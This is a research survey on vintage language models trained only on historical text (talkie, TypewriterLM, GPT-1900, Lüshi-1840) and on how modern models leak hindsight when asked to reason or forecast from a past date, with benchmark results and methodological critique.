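Medical reversals could be used to test models on errors that were corrected later, but only if the correction came after the training cutoff, and most of the new Cochrane verdicts came before it. The recent reversals in Ahmed and colleagues' collection include cases from shortly before and shortly after training, so a model that answers correctly may be repeating what it had read. None of the studies includes events that stayed secret at the time.

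## Models trained only on text from before 1914 or 1931

Most of the medical reversals in the previous section made poor tests because the models had probably read the new verdicts in training. A vintage model, whose training text stops at a chosen historical date, avoids this problem. Its builders know what happened over the following century, which beliefs of the period turned out to be false and what scientists discovered next. The model should know none of it. (Finance researchers build models with yearly cutoffs for a similar reason.)

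Hiding the outcome of a past scientific dispute from a modern model is difficult. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion weights pairs of rival scientific explanations, such as relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, and asked which of the two was a reinterpretation. The model was right in 87% of trials when the explanations had their usual names and in 48% when they were disguised (guessing would give 50%). It still got the disguised relativity case right every time, because the formula is recognizable in any notation. But accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on two control cases that the researchers had constructed. The model can't have read about those in a history of science, so the disguise may also have made the problems harder to understand.

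### talkie-1930 and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published before then.

Levine and colleagues also trained a comparison model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. It did better on standard tests, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

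The twin is useful, but its cutoff isn't its only difference from talkie. It was trained on web pages, which cover different subjects and were digital from the start, whereas all of talkie's training text had to be scanned. In controlled experiments on historical text, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple clean-up rules raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text, so a model trained on it can learn about events after its cutoff.

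Turning talkie into a chatbot carried a similar risk. Levine and colleagues made the first training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. They then used two current models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this introduces anachronisms into talkie's behaviour. An earlier version answered in bulleted lists after this training. The base model is therefore safer to test when studying what people believed.

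A model with a 1930 cutoff may answer as if the year were much earlier. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when 100 copies of talkie were asked what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. Asked for the current US president, talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who held the office in 1930. Another answer named Buchanan and said that Lincoln was expected to succeed him. Both details fit the winter of 1860–61, so at least in this case talkie's answer was consistent with a single period.

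The small OLMo2 base model likewise placed the present well before its cutoff. In talkie's case, the etiquette manuals, one of them from 1859, may have made the chatbot assume an even earlier date. Underwood and colleagues also point out that a model trained only on old text can't necessarily tell the periods within that text apart. Tests of talkie on the beliefs of 1930 should therefore include the date in the prompt, because a mistaken answer could otherwise be one that people had already abandoned by then.

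Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They still listed it as a plan in mid-September, and no successor seems to have come out by early December. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) still count the 13-billion-weight version among the largest vintage models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT of 2022.

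### How surprising later events were

To test talkie on events after its training cutoff, Levine and colleagues measured its surprisal, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", and averaged the results by decade. Surprisal rose after the cutoff, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

A plausible explanation for the two-decade delay is that events of 1935 mostly involved people and countries that newspapers had already written about in 1930, while an event of 1965 might involve a new state, a new politician and a satellite. Once nearly everything in a description is unfamiliar, later events can't be much more surprising. Leakage may also have contributed, because the information known to have leaked into talkie mostly concerns the 1930s and 1940s and would have made those decades seem less surprising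 than they should.

The curve shows that talkie's training text contained little about later events, but not whether talkie could predict any of them, because Levine and colleagues scored only descriptions of what happened. A forecasting test would compare each description with a similarly worded description of something that didn't happen. In the British election of 1945, for example, Attlee's Labour Party defeated Churchill's Conservatives, although most commentators expected Churchill to win. Both men were established politicians by 1930, so swapping their names in a description of the result would reverse the outcome without changing the vocabulary. Doing better than the commentators of the day on hundreds of such pairs would be evidence that talkie has a time-indexed world model. Levine and colleagues call their measurement an early attempt and plan better tests of forecasting.

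### Roosevelt in a model from 1930

When asked who was president in 1936, talkie answered Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, which no text from 1930 could have supplied. It also dated his presidency from 1933 to 1937, which was only his first term, as he stayed in office until 1945. The leaked text may well date from that first term. The 13-billion-weight model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

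Levine and colleagues explain that later text can get into the training data when a library records the wrong date for a modern document, or when an old book contains a later introduction or footnotes. They built a classifier that looks for short sequences of words that would be out of place before 1931, and used it to remove suspicious documents. It missed some, and they are working on a more advanced one.

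Modern-looking words and dates are unreliable signs that a text was written after the cutoff. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, built a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and trained models of up to 349 million weights on it. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish word for telephone appeared in 72,719 documents. A loan from 1908 ran until 1968, a comic sketch from 1905 was set in 1953, and the scanning software had changed 1289 to 1989 in an encyclopedia. The loan and the sketch describe times decades after they were written, so a filter that confuses the time described with the time of writing would remove authentic text.

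Kocur therefore excluded a document for containing later years only if its spelling was also modern, since Polish spelling rules changed in 1918. Checking the library's dates could not replace this test. Of the nearly 4,000 documents from outside Polish digital libraries, 13 were scans of modern editions from lending collections, and the date field identified none of them. After the clean-up, between 0.04% and 0.38% of the training text still dated from after the cutoff, including eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s.

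### Telling leakage from ignorance

If a model can't answer a question about 1950, its training text may not cover 1950, or the model may be too weak to recall what it learned. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that accounts for both possibilities. Its model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of these tokens came from books in Harvard's library.

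They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries. First they measured surprisal, as Levine and colleagues had done. For TypewriterLM, it averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.60 for those after it. For talkie, the averages were 1.14 and 1.61. Surprisal for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly level over the whole period. For the vintage models, the rise began a little before the cutoff, perhaps because most books about an event appear years after it.

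Luo and colleagues consider surprisal insufficient, since an average over hundreds of events can hide a few that leaked. So they also asked each model whether it knew about an event, what it was and when it happened. They removed events whose description contained a year, and kept the 1,744 that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could answer questions about. Gemini then marked the answers. The strict mark required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, and the relaxed mark didn't require the year. Correct answers about events before the cutoff show that the model can recall what it has read, while correct answers about later events point to leakage.

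Besides talkie and TypewriterLM, the tests covered three smaller vintage models, including GPT-1900, which comes up again below in connection with physics. The table gives strict and relaxed results for the versions trained to answer questions, where such versions exist.

| | Cutoff | Events before cutoff recalled | Events after cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (13 billion weights) | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
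| TypewriterLM (7.24 billion) | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (3.29 billion) | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox (0.34 billion) | 1899 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (1.2 billion) | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's failure to recall any event from after 1875 isn't evidence against leakage, because it couldn't recall events from before 1875 either. The same problem affects TypewriterLM to a lesser degree. It recalled one of 1,168 events from after its cutoff (0.1%), but only about 6% of the events from before it. If it recalls leaked events at that same 6% rate, one success suggests that about sixteen had leaked. This estimate is rough, but it shows why a low rate from a model with poor recall is only weak evidence against leakage.

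The test also misses leaks that other questions reveal. Talkie scored 0.0% on the strict mark, although it can name Roosevelt and the New Deal. In an earlier run, it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. Whether a leak shows up evidently depends on the question's wording and on chance. Luo and colleagues add that their test can't detect leaked attitudes, such as the social values of a later period.

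Two of TypewriterLM's leaks were traced to misdated periodicals. The model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library catalogues often date a periodical's volumes by the year it began, so a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States* that described the new republic entered the collection dated 1882, and a journal of the House of Representatives that mentioned the Act was dated 1789.

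### Annals written after the cutoff

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, built a vintage model for Classical Chinese, in which most digital texts have no publication date. The model has 983 million weights and was trained on 12,262 books that Liu judged to have been written before 1840.

The first attempt failed because it used a simple rule that dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. The rule assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting collection contained little from after 1644 except scattered pieces of much later text. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, it correctly supplied the next, which began in 1851. For the second attempt, a modern language model sorted the books by title and opening text, and further rules removed passages containing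 later names.

Liu tested the repaired model on the annals in the *Draft History of Qing*, which cover the years 1645 to 1911 in order. Scholars compiled the work between 1914 and 1927, so the time described changes from one entry to the next while the time of writing stays nearly the same. Descriptions of events from a newspaper or Wikipedia have a similar advantage, but the annals are longer and more uniform, and one man drafted all the chapters for 1736 to 1874.

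Some years may be harder to predict for any model, so Liu compared the vintage model with a modern one, Qwen 2.5. If h is the vintage model's average surprisal per character and h′ is Qwen's, the measure is

(h/h′ for events after 1840) ÷ (h/h′ for events up to 1820).

The vintage model's value was 1.38, where 1 would mean that it has no particular trouble with the later years. It needed 4% fewer bits than Qwen for the earlier entries and 33% more for the later ones. For four other modern models, the value was between 0.99 and 1.01.

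h/h′ rose gradually from its lowest value, 0.88 in the 1770s, and climbed faster from the 1820s, still before the cutoff. Court historians compiled the chronicle of each reign after it ended, and the one for 1821 to 1850 was not ready until 1856. A model whose text stops at 1840 was therefore trained on few of the official records of the previous two decades. The same delay appears in biographies. The model could usually match people who died before 1800 with their courtesy names (the formal names that educated Chinese used), but for people born between 1760 and 1800 it was right only 43% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

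Liu also trained smaller models to check what affects the measure. One used only the text from before 1840. Another used the same text plus court records and other books from later reigns, which added 2.7%. The two performed almost identically on the annals up to the 1810s. Their performance diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin, and the measure fell from 1.33 to 1.16. Thinner coverage of the later years may explain some of the remaining excess.

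Another comparison shows what goes wrong when the two dates are confused. Liu had spliced the *Draft History* onto an older chronicle, printed in 1873, that runs up to 1644. The failed first model seemed to have a clear limit at 1644, because its surprisal relative to Qwen jumped there. But the *Draft History* also has some chapters on the years 1616 to 1643. On these, the failed model's surprisal was 1.27 times Qwen's, compared with 1.04 for the same years in the older chronicle. The jump came from the change of book and not from the year described. (The two books follow different courts, so they don't report the same events.)

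Liu cautions that the test detects which years' records a model was trained on. The *Draft History* draws heavily on earlier court records, so a model trained on those records has already seen some of its wording. About 17% of the six-character sequences in the entries up to 1820 also occur in the training text, compared with only 2% to 4% of those in entries after the 1840s. Unlike most other tests, this one separates the time described from the time of writing, but a model could pass it by remembering phrases, without representing the events or anyone's beliefs about them.

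Testing the finished model also misses small amounts of leakage. Liu searched the training text for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used, and found several books that were probably from after the cutoff, as well as 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic. None of the tests on the finished model revealed them.

### Discovery as a test

Text from 1900 contains measurements that scientists of the time could not explain. A dated-belief model would reproduce the explanations they attempted, but a model that had learned something about the world the text describes might anticipate a later finding. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends giving a model only the observations known at the time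 and some consistency requirements, to see whether it invents principles similar to Einstein's. If AI can rediscover old theories this way but finds no new ones, the paper argues, part of the difficulty may lie in physics itself.

Michael Hla has tried a version of this with GPT-1900, in his project *Machina Mirabilis*. The base model has 3.29 billion weights and was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Hla trained it further on physics texts and conversations, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to make it reason about observations that classical physics could not explain. These were radioactive decay, the spectrum of light from hot bodies, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 on the physics evaluation and names a later version as the best.

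The score is weak evidence of discovery. The model is asked to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails, whereas physicists in 1900 first had to realize that it did. Reinforcement learning can also pass on modern knowledge, because whoever designs the reward knows the right answer. If vague answers that happen to point towards quantum theory get higher rewards than others, the model will learn to give them regardless of what it understood before.

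Later knowledge can also leak into these models in several ways. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and Hla has since trained a cleaner one. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* reports that the foundation for the physics models had extra training on physics texts up to 1905. By then Planck had introduced energy quanta to explain the light from hot bodies, and Rutherford and Soddy had explained radioactivity as one element changing into another. Of the three problems, only the photoelectric effect still lacked its modern explanation, which Einstein published in June 1905. Luo and colleagues add that GPT-1900 learned to answer questions from responses that modern models had written freely. Hla's *GPT-1905*, trained on about 40 billion tokens from just before Einstein's paper, would better suit a test on the photon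 or special relativity.

If GPT-1900 had failed completely, that would also have proved little, because a model this weak could not be expected to discover quantum theory. It recalls about one in eighteen events from before its cutoff, and the base model scores 37% on easy school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. Scanning errors and the wording of the tests probably each account for part of this. When Luo and colleagues had questions about everyday activities rewritten in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, while the score of Qwen 3, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

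*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) objects that a larger model would fail too. It argues that finding regularities in text would never produce the axiom Planck needed, because neither the data nor the existing rules could supply it, and that he adopted it because the alternative was physically unacceptable. The history supports this argument less than it seems to. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements, which is a search for regularities, and only in the following weeks did he look for assumptions that would yield it. The paper has a better case in general relativity, where it cites Zahavy's argument that Newton's theory faced no decisive failure when Einstein began. A model trained on text up to 1911 would have had little more evidence than a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

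Levine and colleagues obtained a modest positive result with computer programming, which also came after the cutoff. They showed vintage models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts per problem. The models solved far fewer problems than their modern twins, but improved slowly with size. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

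This shows that a vintage model can work with an idea that no author in its training text had. But the prompt supplied the examples, just as it supplies the puzzling observations in the physics test. A model that reasons well from a prompt could be predicting what an intelligent reader of 1930 would write next, and may have only a dated-belief model of everything outside the prompt. A discovery would be better evidence of a world model if the vintage model had to combine evidence scattered through its training text that no one at the time had put together.

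### Asking about a belief that was later corrected

A more direct test would ask a vintage model about a claim that was widely believed in its period but later proved false. No published study seems to have done this. Talkie's cutoff falls between Painter's count of 48 human chromosomes and the correction to 46 in 1956, so a study could compare the probabilities the model gives to 48, 46 and a few other numbers.

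Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess which situations the model would rate as good or bad. Participants who talked to talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. However, the model's moral judgments can't be checked against agreed facts, and the researchers caution that a conversation with talkie doesn't establish what people of its time believed.

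Sturgeon and colleagues have suitable questions, but they used them on a modern model playing historical characters. For Darwin, they asked for 120 false statements that he would have accepted in about 1882, half from his field and half from general misconceptions. The same statements could be used to test a vintage model with a cutoff in the 1880s. A historian would have to check the list first, because the instructions for producing it give phlogiston as an example of a superseded theory, and chemists had abandoned phlogiston long before 1882.

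Such a test would need to distinguish good inference from leakage, since both can produce the corrected answer. One way is to compare a mistake that readers could have spotted from text available at the time with one that they could not. In 1912 British scientists announced that an early human had been found at Piltdown, and in 1953 others showed that someone had combined a human skull with an ape's jaw. But the anatomist David Waterston had argued in print in 1913 that the skull and jaw did not belong together, so a model with a cutoff of 1930 could doubt the find by giving his view more weight than most writers of the time did. Astronomers in 1930 also believed that Mercury always keeps the same face to the Sun. Radar measurements in 1965 showed that it turns once in 59 days, and nothing in print by 1930 would have led a reader to that number. If talkie doubted Piltdown and also gave 59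 days for Mercury, leakage would be the likely explanation for both. If it doubted Piltdown but was wrong about Mercury, as everyone was in 1930, it might have weighed the Piltdown evidence better than most writers of the time.

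## Modern models asked to speak from a past date

A vintage model contains little information about the years after its cutoff, apart from leakage, which Luo and colleagues found hard to remove completely. But training one is expensive, and the existing ones are weak. It would be far easier to give a modern model a past date, such as 1940, and have it answer as someone would have then. The modern model's training data includes textbooks from 1940 and also what later authors wrote on the same subjects, so to answer well it has to separate what people believed in 1940 from what it learned from later text.

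### Continuing a book from 1913

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914. They told it the year and asked it to continue in the same style for at least 200 words. They then used RoBERTa, a smaller model they had trained to date texts, to estimate when the passages were published. The estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for real passages and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations.

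They measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of estimated dates, which is 0 if the distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.310 for GPT-4o with one example of period prose in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples did not help. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small vintage model. Fine-tuning worked as well as vintage training on this measure, with GPT-4o-mini reaching 0.002 after training on about 2,000 passages and their real continuations.

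The judge probably relies on style, so the researchers also tested content. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was about Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and another about beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus before they recognized it as a nutritional deficiency. They wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the pairs, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with different groups until they had tested every passage.

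| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Real passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts found it plausible for 1914 | 48% | 64% | 80% | – |
| Experts picked it as the real one of four | 4% | 10% | 30% | 56% |

The experts found the first task hard and often had to look things up. In the second, they only had to pick the real passage out of four answers. They mistook an answer from the fine-tuned model for the real passage fairly often, though much less often than they would have if the imitation were perfect. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the answers contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which no writer of 1914 could have written.

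Fine-tuning on two hundred passages can't have taught GPT-4o-mini what people thought about the fifty subjects in each test group. Either the model had already learned much of this and fine-tuning brought it out, or fine-tuning taught it a style of writing that made experts more willing to accept its answers.

### Answers from a specified viewpoint

*Chronologic*, which Underwood and colleagues published in September 2026, is broader, with 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records and books printed in Bombay and Tokyo. The researchers avoided famous works because models may have memorized them. When they masked obscure names in some of the books, four models failed to supply any of the names in 240 attempts.

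Each question specifies whose viewpoint the answer should take. One question, to be answered as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have in 1922, is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One wrong answer comes from a British government commission of 1882, which credited Macaulay. The date alone is therefore not enough to answer correctly, because people of the same period disagreed.

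For models whose probabilities are public, the researchers checked whether the real answer was more probable than the wrong ones. Talkie did best. On questions that call for a written passage, it assigned the real answer the highest probability 25% of the time, against 14% for its modern twin and 9% for Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion weights. Modern models can do worse than guessing on these questions because many of the wrong answers are in modern prose, which the models rate as more probable.

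In the other version of the test, models write their own answers, and a Claude model compares them with real answers and wrong ones. The researchers scaled the scores for the writing questions so that real answers average 90.

| | Filling gaps | Writing passages | Knowledge and inference | Date error (years) | Resemblance to human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chatbot version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
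| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, shuffled viewpoints | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | −3.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

The 2025 finding that prompting fails to produce period style no longer holds for the strongest models. On average, GPT-4o's answers seemed 79 years too modern, while GPT-6-Astra's were off by four years. Models are still weakest at writing, where GPT-5.6 had the best score, 71.7. They overdo whatever now seems strange about the period, so characters say "thee" and "thou" where they should not, and women become too pious. Yet when the researchers asked reasoning models to choose between their own weak answer and the real one, the models picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time.

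Giving GPT-5.4 the viewpoint from a different question lowered its writing score by 14 points, to 54. The drop shows that the viewpoint matters, but the remaining score suggests that much of the credit is for answers that would suit many writers of the period.

Only 62 of the questions directly test for hindsight, by checking whether a model declines to answer when the answer was not yet known. The main results combine these with 172 other questions on knowledge and inference, but GPT-6-Astra's score of 96.1 implies only about nine failures among all 234, so it must have handled most of the 62 correctly. However, declining a question about something not yet known is easier than giving an opinion that later events have not influenced.

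### Forecasts of events the model has read about

Forecasting questions are better for measuring hindsight, because a model that knows the outcome will do too well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared models that had to ignore an outcome with models that had never learned it. They scored forecasts with the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the probability the model gives to an event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

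Li and colleagues asked nine models 477 yes-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 were settled before April 2024, the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and 276 after January 2025, the latest. With no instruction about dates, the models' Brier scores (lower is better) averaged about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The researchers then told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. This instruction closed 48% of the gap, leaving about 0.07. It closed 91% of the gap for questions about business but only 33% for those about politics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars so heavily.

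A slight influence of the known outcome on each answer could produce a gap of 0.07. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of a forecast made without hindsight and the known outcome, with weight w on the outcome. The error is then multiplied by 1 − w, and the Brier score by (1 − w)². A fall from 0.24 to 0.17 corresponds to a w of about 0.16. For an event that happened, that would raise a forecast from 40% to about 50%, and nobody who looked at a single answer would notice.

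Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, which suggests that the earlier questions were not simply easier. But the humans answered within two weeks of each question's opening, while the models had to answer as if from January 2023. For a model that followed this instruction, events in 2025 would be harder to predict than events in 2023. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text probably included the outcomes, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was that September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could know about, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

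Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Over 98% of the reasoning mentioned nothing after the stated date, but a gap remained, and it was larger for models trained specifically to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067). The hindsight was sometimes explicit. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated from past wars that the chance of a lasting ceasefire in Ukraine by January 2024 was 10% to 20%, then answered 4%. A careful forecaster might also have said 4%, so this kind of hindsight can be detected only in averages over many questions.

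### Wording, checking and recall

Small changes to the prompt make a large difference to how much hindsight a model shows. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less hindsight than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Instructions also worked better before the question than after it. A model that reliably tracked the date should respond to all these prompts in the same way. The small OLMo2 model's response to a year in the prompt was similarly shallow. It repeated the year when asked but seldom adjusted its verb tenses.

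Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, compare models' use of information from after a stated date to hindsight bias, in which people find an event more predictable once they know it happened. They tested three older models on facts the models could recall when no date was given. One task asked for a company's share price a year after the stated date. Without further instruction, GPT-4o came within 3% of the real price in 87% of cases. When the prompt also forbade later information, this fell to 7%.

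However, GPT-4o's answers also moved farther from the forecasts of human analysts, from an average distance of 72 dollars to 491. GPT-4o had stopped giving the true price but had not started giving one that an analyst of the time would have given. A few extreme answers could explain that average. Gemini 1.5 Pro's distance grew only from 78 to 85 dollars, while its hindsight fell from 36% to 6%.

Having a model check its own answer often reduced hindsight. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to answer as if it were a week before an unexpected event, it gave the event's exact date 60% of the time without the check and 3% of the time with it. But when models had to list notable research papers published before a given date, no method brought any model's rate of hindsight below 38%.

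Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models write a short sentence before answering. In Self-Recall, the model restates the date after which it should use no information. In Question-Recall, it lists relevant facts from before that date, with their years. The researchers tested both on 900 wars, battles and other events since the thirteenth century, and kept only events whose year the model could give correctly. They then set a date in the same year as the event or up to nine years earlier, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered no 72.0% of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5% with Self-Recall followed by Question-Recall.

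Llama had learned when every event took place, so its errors came from not using that knowledge. But the correct answer was "no" at every date in this test, so a prompt could also have raised the score just by making the model more likely to answer "no". Adding events from before the stated date would show whether a prompt helped the model use what it had learned or only made it answer "no" more often.

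Recall helped at least as much on multiple-choice questions where the later event matters only as a cause of something else. The same combination raised Llama's success rate on these questions from 39.0% to 58.6% and GPT-4o's from 50.5% to 66.4%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's rate to 25.1%, probably because it led the model to bring up later facts. Asai and colleagues did not measure forecasts, so their results don't show how much recall could reduce the remaining gap in Brier scores.

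Ding and colleagues instead trained two Qwen 2.5 models to explain whether a proposed answer to a question relied on information from after a given date. This reduced hindsight in the models' own answers by 42 and 38 percentage points on average, although the training never directly rewarded them for answering well. The result suggests that the models had already learned roughly when many facts became known. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations used in training, and the models may have learned some of the dates from them.

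### A separate model for every year

To measure hindsight on a particular task, a researcher needs a similar model without it. *DatedGPT* provides twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 100 billion tokens. To keep later knowledge out of the examples that teach the models to follow instructions, the developers limited each example to words from a document of the right year, plus a fixed list of function words such as conjunctions and pronouns.

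They asked the models whether each of 61,290 news headlines was good, bad or neutral for a company's share price, and coded the answers as 1, −1 and 0. Let s be the rating from the model whose text stopped before the headline's year, s′ the rating from the 2024 model, and r the share's return on the next day. They fitted

r = β₁s + β₂(s′ − s) + adjustments for the company and the day.

If the 2024 model's rating differs from the earlier model's because its training text covers what happened next, the difference should help predict the return, and β₂ should be positive. The estimate of β₂ was positive and more than ten times its standard error. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference went with an extra return of 26.4 basis points, or about a quarter of a percent.

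This figure probably overstates hindsight. The right-hand side equals (β₁ − β₂)s + β₂s′, so β₂ is positive whenever the second rating adds anything useful to the first. Two analysts who read the same headline independently would also predict better together than either would alone, even with no knowledge of the future. Replacing the 2024 model with another model whose training data ends before the headline would show how much of the 26.4 points comes from having a second rating.

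The effect is smaller in a simpler comparison that uses each set of ratings alone. The earlier models' ratings predicted 28.3 basis points per standard deviation, and the 2024 model's ratings predicted 33.0. Even this difference could partly reflect better training text, since the 2024 model also scored slightly higher on general tests.

### Memory that did not improve a forecast

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, looked for the same effect in forecasts of the American economy. They first tested memory by giving models only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asking whether growth had been above 2%. The score is the chance that a model rates a random strong quarter above a random weak one. Models that could not have learned most of the answers still reached up to 0.64, so the usual baseline of 0.5 is too low. Seven modern models scored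 from 0.66 to 0.83, and six of them clearly beat a series of yearly models, each tested only on quarters after its own cutoff.

The researchers then had the models read statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and rate features such as how restrictive its policy was. They fed the ratings into a statistical forecast of current growth. With ratings from models that could have known the outcome, the forecast's typical error was between 3.4% lower and 0.9% higher than with ratings from the yearly models. None of these differences was statistically significant.

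But the comparison could reliably detect only reductions of 8.8% to 13.1%. It covered just 50 quarters, and the sign of the effect depended on whether 2020 or 2021 was left out. The statistical forecast was no better than the average of past growth. The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest benefit from hindsight. It also relied on memory less directly than the Metaculus questions did, because nobody asked the models for the growth figure when they read the documents.

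Some models can recall past outcomes without using that memory in their answers. For *HindsightBench* (2026), Jia gave 15 models monthly economic data, asked for trading ideas, and measured how much more often the ideas were pessimistic in crisis months, such as October 2008, than in calm ones. Adding the date to the same data widened this difference in all six models from 2026. It had no clear effect on Llama 3.1 70B, even though that model could recall the direction of past outcomes 68% of the time.

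Jia also put false dates on the data, five and a half years off, and in many of the newer models the pessimism shifted with the false date. This shows that the models associate a mood with a period, but the mood need not come from hindsight. Investors were already gloomy in October 2008, so a model that associated that month only with what people wrote at the time would give the same answers.

### Features for dates and for hindsight

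Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked for internal differences between hindsight and honest forecasting in two models with 27 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to a recognizable topic or pattern.

The researchers started with questions from prediction markets, where prices record what people expected at the time. They counted a model's answer as aware of the date if it picked the outcome the market considered most likely, and as hindsight if it picked an unlikely outcome that later happened. They then looked for features that were active more often in one group of answers than in the other.

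Researchers found candidate features for both hindsight and awareness of dates. Suppressing the candidate hindsight features made no useful difference, so there is no evidence yet that hindsight has a feature of its own. Amplifying a feature linked to awareness of dates did reduce hindsight in other tasks. In Gemma 3, only one of five candidates worked, a feature labelled "by and before".

One task was to predict, as of January 2021, which companies Microsoft would want to buy. The unaltered model named Activision Blizzard, whose purchase Microsoft announced a year later, in seven of eight answers. With a date feature amplified, that fell to three. In one published example, the altered model's reasoning mentioned the deal and included the point that nobody could have known of it in January 2021, and the model recommended three other companies. That is better than citing the deal, but leaving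 Activision out because the deal later happened also relies on hindsight, and an analyst in 2021 might well have named it.

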